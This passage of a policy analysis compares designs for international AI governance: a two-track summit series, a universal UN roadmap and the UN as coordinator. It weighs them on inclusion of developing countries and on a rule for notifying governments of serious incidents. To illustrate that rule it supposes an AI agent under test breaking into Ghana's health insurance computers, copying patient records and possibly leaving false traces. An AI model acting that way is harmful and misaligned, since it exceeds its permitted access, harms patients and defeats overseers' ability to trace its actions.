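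All 15 countries on the list endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, but none is African or Latin American. The other 13 original signatories, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, would move down to Track 2. The list is also much narrower than the criteria, because if meeting one criterion were enough, any country drafting an AI law could qualify under the last one.

Track 1 governments would control most of the series. Only they could bid to host, and they would vote on hosts two years ahead. A committee of Track 1 members would set Track 1's agenda and could propose guests for Track 2. The host would set Track 2's agenda. The previous, current and next hosts would plan together, as successive presidencies of the EU's Council do, with help from a small permanent staff.

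Hosting would rotate among regions where feasible, and the Track 1 countries in each region would compete to host. The proposed list of Track 1 countries includes none from Africa or Latin America, so neither region could ever host. Switzerland, the host for 2027, would not have been eligible either, although Velasco and colleagues want neutral venues.

The committee would make it harder for a host to drop frontier safety, as France and India largely did. But hosts would keep the final say over what their summit produces, so a determined host could discuss the subject and still leave it out of the declaration.

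### Would developing countries get only the benefits?

One objection to this design is that most developing countries would discuss the benefits of AI while others made the safety decisions. Velasco and colleagues assign decisions on advanced AI to Track 1 and recommend that any political declarations concentrate on it. Of the four degrees of inclusion, a Track 2 government would have presence at the summit but no formal part in setting the safety agenda or shaping the text.

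Track 1 would include China and India, so the division isn't simply between rich and poor countries. But Kenya would still be in the group that discusses opportunities, even though it has tested AI agents for fraud in Kiswahili.

Velasco and colleagues expected complaints about "a small club of rich countries". They reply that a small group is more likely to reach an agreement that people can act on, and that countries with fewer resources already take part in global institutions that deal with AI more broadly. They propose reviewing the membership criteria periodically, which could let more countries in, and keeping in regular contact with the UN. They also call for ways to make the summits' results meet the needs of the Global South, but don't design any.

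The reply about other institutions is weak, because a seat at a meeting on AI and development doesn't give a country a say in how dangerous a model is allowed to be. The argument about small groups has more support, since the later, larger summits did lose their focus on frontier AI. But the larger of the two groups in Seoul endorsed the stronger text, so protecting frontier AI's place on the agenda seems to matter more than keeping the group small.

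A few amendments could keep the protected agenda and answer much of the objection. Track 1 could reserve four seats for countries chosen by regional groups that would otherwise have few or no members. With 20 members, it would still be smaller than the group of ministers in Seoul. It could also count experience of testing models as a qualification, which would help Kenya. And it could publish its drafts so that Track 2 governments could propose changes and get a written reply. Each new member might object, but the hardest members to reconcile, the United States and China, are already on the list.

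### One agreement for every country

*Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Camelli and de Mooij, 2026) proposes a Global AI Governance Roadmap, a single agreement that all UN members would negotiate. Its six annexes would cover the evaluation of frontier models, reliable public information, access to AI infrastructure, governments' own use of AI, compatibility between national rules, and coordination among institutions.

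They concede that the OECD and the G7 can move faster on technical standards. But they argue that rules made by small clubs would reflect the members' power, and that only the UN can bring together the governments that regulate AI, the companies that build it and the people it affects. They cite a count of 2,220 AI governance initiatives worldwide in November 2025. In their view, work on climate change, migration and pandemics advanced only when governments combined scattered efforts in one agreement.

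Combining safety and access in one text would also give developing countries something to bargain with. A government that wants computing power could support common safety tests in return for help getting it. But combining the two could delay both, because a dispute over money might hold up an agreement on testing.

The annex on frontier models would contain shared risk categories, minimum transparency requirements and disclosure thresholds, the points at which a developer has to reveal something about a model. If two countries tested the same model for help with cyberattacks, shared categories would let their officials compare the results, and the developer would know in advance which result it had to disclose. Camelli and de Mooij leave the thresholds themselves to the UN Scientific Panel and national regulators. They expect the Panel to validate safety data and define how to test models,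 which goes well beyond its current job of reviewing existing research.

Under their 24-month timetable, governments would spend the first six months agreeing on the structure, the next year developing the content and the last six months negotiating. If the 24 months began in January 2026, when they published the plan, the negotiations would start in July 2027, two months after the last UN Dialogue session the General Assembly has arranged. The plan is probably already behind schedule, since governments were supposed to endorse the six annexes in the first phase and the Geneva session produced no negotiated text.

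Bąk and colleagues care more about what happens between meetings than about a single agreement. They wanted the Geneva session to end with a short list of workstreams, each led by named people from a balanced mix of regions. Governments would report regularly, and outside groups would have a formal way to submit evidence.

They suggest learning from the Universal Periodic Review, in which UN members take turns answering other governments' questions about their human rights record. For AI, a government might have to explain every few years what it had done about testing or incident reports. Nobody could force it to give a good answer, but any failure to answer would be on record. Such a review would be much easier to start than a treaty, and it would suit small countries if they could submit short reports and get help preparing them.

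The World Internet Conference proposes a more ambitious version of the universal design. It wants a UN platform with authority to set standards and oversee how countries apply them, and eventually binding conventions. In an emergency, countries could use joint procedures to suspend a risky experiment or stop the deployment of a model. These powers would suit the worst cases of lost control, but the United States is very unlikely to accept them.

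### The UN as a coordinator

An anonymous speaker at the Brookings event that Tanner and colleagues summarise thought the UN's most plausible role was as "conductor of an orchestra". It would use the relationships it already has to coordinate existing institutions, without creating new frameworks. For example, the OECD could keep defining incidents and safety institutes could keep developing tests, while the UN helped other countries use the results.

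This design is the cheapest, and Washington is least likely to resist it. It also suits a Dialogue that has no budget of its own and an uncertain future. Camelli and de Mooij accept part of the argument, since their roadmap would leave standard-setting to existing technical bodies.

A coordinator, however, can only work with what the existing bodies produce. If none of them asks developers to say when they would stop, coordinating them won't get the question asked. A country that belongs to none of these bodies would also depend on the UN to pass on whatever they choose to share.

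Chesterman's point about the power of private firms applies to all these plans, because moving a discussion from a summit to the UN does not give a government any control over a developer. But it may give that government a right to information, and the plans differ most in practice on this right.

### One rule under three designs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent gets into the computers of Ghana's health insurance scheme and copies patients' records. A proposed international rule would require the developer's home government to tell any affected government within 72 hours of a serious incident. None of the three designs includes this exact rule, so the table shows how each would probably handle it.

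| Question | Two tracks | Universal roadmap | UN as coordinator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who drafts it? | Track 1 governments, with AI companies in the room | All UN members, using notes from experts | Nobody; existing bodies keep their own rules |
| Who can block it? | Any major member, in practice; the plan has no voting rule | Any state, if members insist on consensus; after a vote, the losers can ignore a non-binding text | Nobody needs to approve a rule, but any body can refuse to share information |
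| Who receives the notice? | Track 1 members, unless they agree to include others | Every affected state, and possibly all states | Members of existing channels, and anyone they choose to tell |
| Who can act on it? | The US over the company; Ghana only if someone tells it | The US over the company; Ghana over its own systems | The US over the company; Ghana only if someone passes on the warning |

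With two tracks, the people drafting the rule would know the subject well. Officials who supervise developers could work out with the companies what counts as serious and which technical details to send. But Ghana would be in Track 2, so its right to a warning would depend on whether the drafters had thought of countries like it.

In the universal design, Ghana could insist on that right during the negotiations. The drafters would then have to decide how much to tell other countries. If the agent got in through an unrepaired flaw, a detailed notice to 193 governments could help attackers find other systems with the same flaw. A sensible rule would be to send the details to Ghana at once and a short general warning to other countries.

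The workstreams that Bąk and colleagues propose would help after the first few incidents. Governments could report how many notices they had sent and how long each took, and a hospital or researcher in Accra could submit evidence of an intrusion that nobody had reported.

As coordinator, the UN could keep a list of officials to call in each country and encourage everyone to use the OECD's definition of an incident. That could work within months. But the US-China channel would not cover Ghana, and a company's report of the intrusion to officials in California would not inform anyone in Ghana.

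All three designs also depend on what national law requires companies to report. Even if California's law covered this intrusion, a company could meet the law's 15-day deadline and still report too late for the 72-hour rule. An international deadline would work only if governments set a shorter one for their own developers.

The World Internet Conference cites a useful model, the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted in 1986, months after the Chernobyl disaster. The convention requires a state to notify any country the accident may affect, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency. The nuclear field also has a common scale for rating the severity of events, which AI lacks.

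The comparison fails because an AI agent's actions may be harder to detect than a radiation leak. Instruments at a Swedish power station picked up radiation from Chernobyl before the Soviet government announced the accident, so a government that hides a large release can expect to be caught. An AI agent may leave few traces, or false ones. Chesterman thinks minimum transparency rules should make it possible to trace an AI system's actions to a person, company or state. Without such rules, Ghana might discover the theft and not know whom to ask about it.

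### When small groups opened their rules

In other fields, governments have written rules in a small group and then invited others to join. In 2015, the OECD and the G20 agreed on measures to stop companies from shifting profits to low-tax countries. A year later, they opened the work to other governments through the Inclusive Framework, which now has more than 140 members. The newcomers could help negotiate later rules, but first they had to accept minimum standards that others had written.

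Many developing countries joined but remained dissatisfied. African governments led a campaign in the General Assembly for a UN tax convention, which states are now negotiating. Camelli and de Mooij say that a UN roadmap for AI might raise worries about duplication, and they give the tension between these two processes as an example.

Something similar happened with cybercrime. The Council of Europe opened its Budapest Convention for signature in 2001, and dozens of countries outside Europe have joined. Russia refused and later started the process that led the General Assembly to adopt a separate UN treaty in December 2024. Exclusion from the drafting was at most part of the explanation, because Russia had its own reasons, including a dislike of foreign access to data on its territory.

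Both cases suggest that many countries will sign up to rules they did not write if doing so is useful, but that some will later seek a forum where they can write their own. If Track 1 produced a strong agreement, countries in Track 2 might well take the subject to the UN.

Any government that joins a tax or cybercrime agreement can use its rules, because it can tax a business on its territory or send the police to seize a server. But a country with no frontier AI developer has nobody to apply a testing rule to. The small group also has less reason to seek that country's agreement. A tax haven can undermine a tax deal, whereas few countries could offer a frontier developer the chips and electricity it needs to move there.

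For most countries, then, the main gain from joining would be information, much of which the small group could share without adding members. For incidents, the most practical arrangement is probably a mixture of the designs, in which the governments that supervise developers draft the technical definitions and every country, whichever track it is in, has the right from the first day to be warned. For rules about when a developer must stop, governments outside the group need more than information, because they would bear the risk of a threshold set too high. They should have some part in setting it, and the reserved seats in Track 1 would be one way to give them that.
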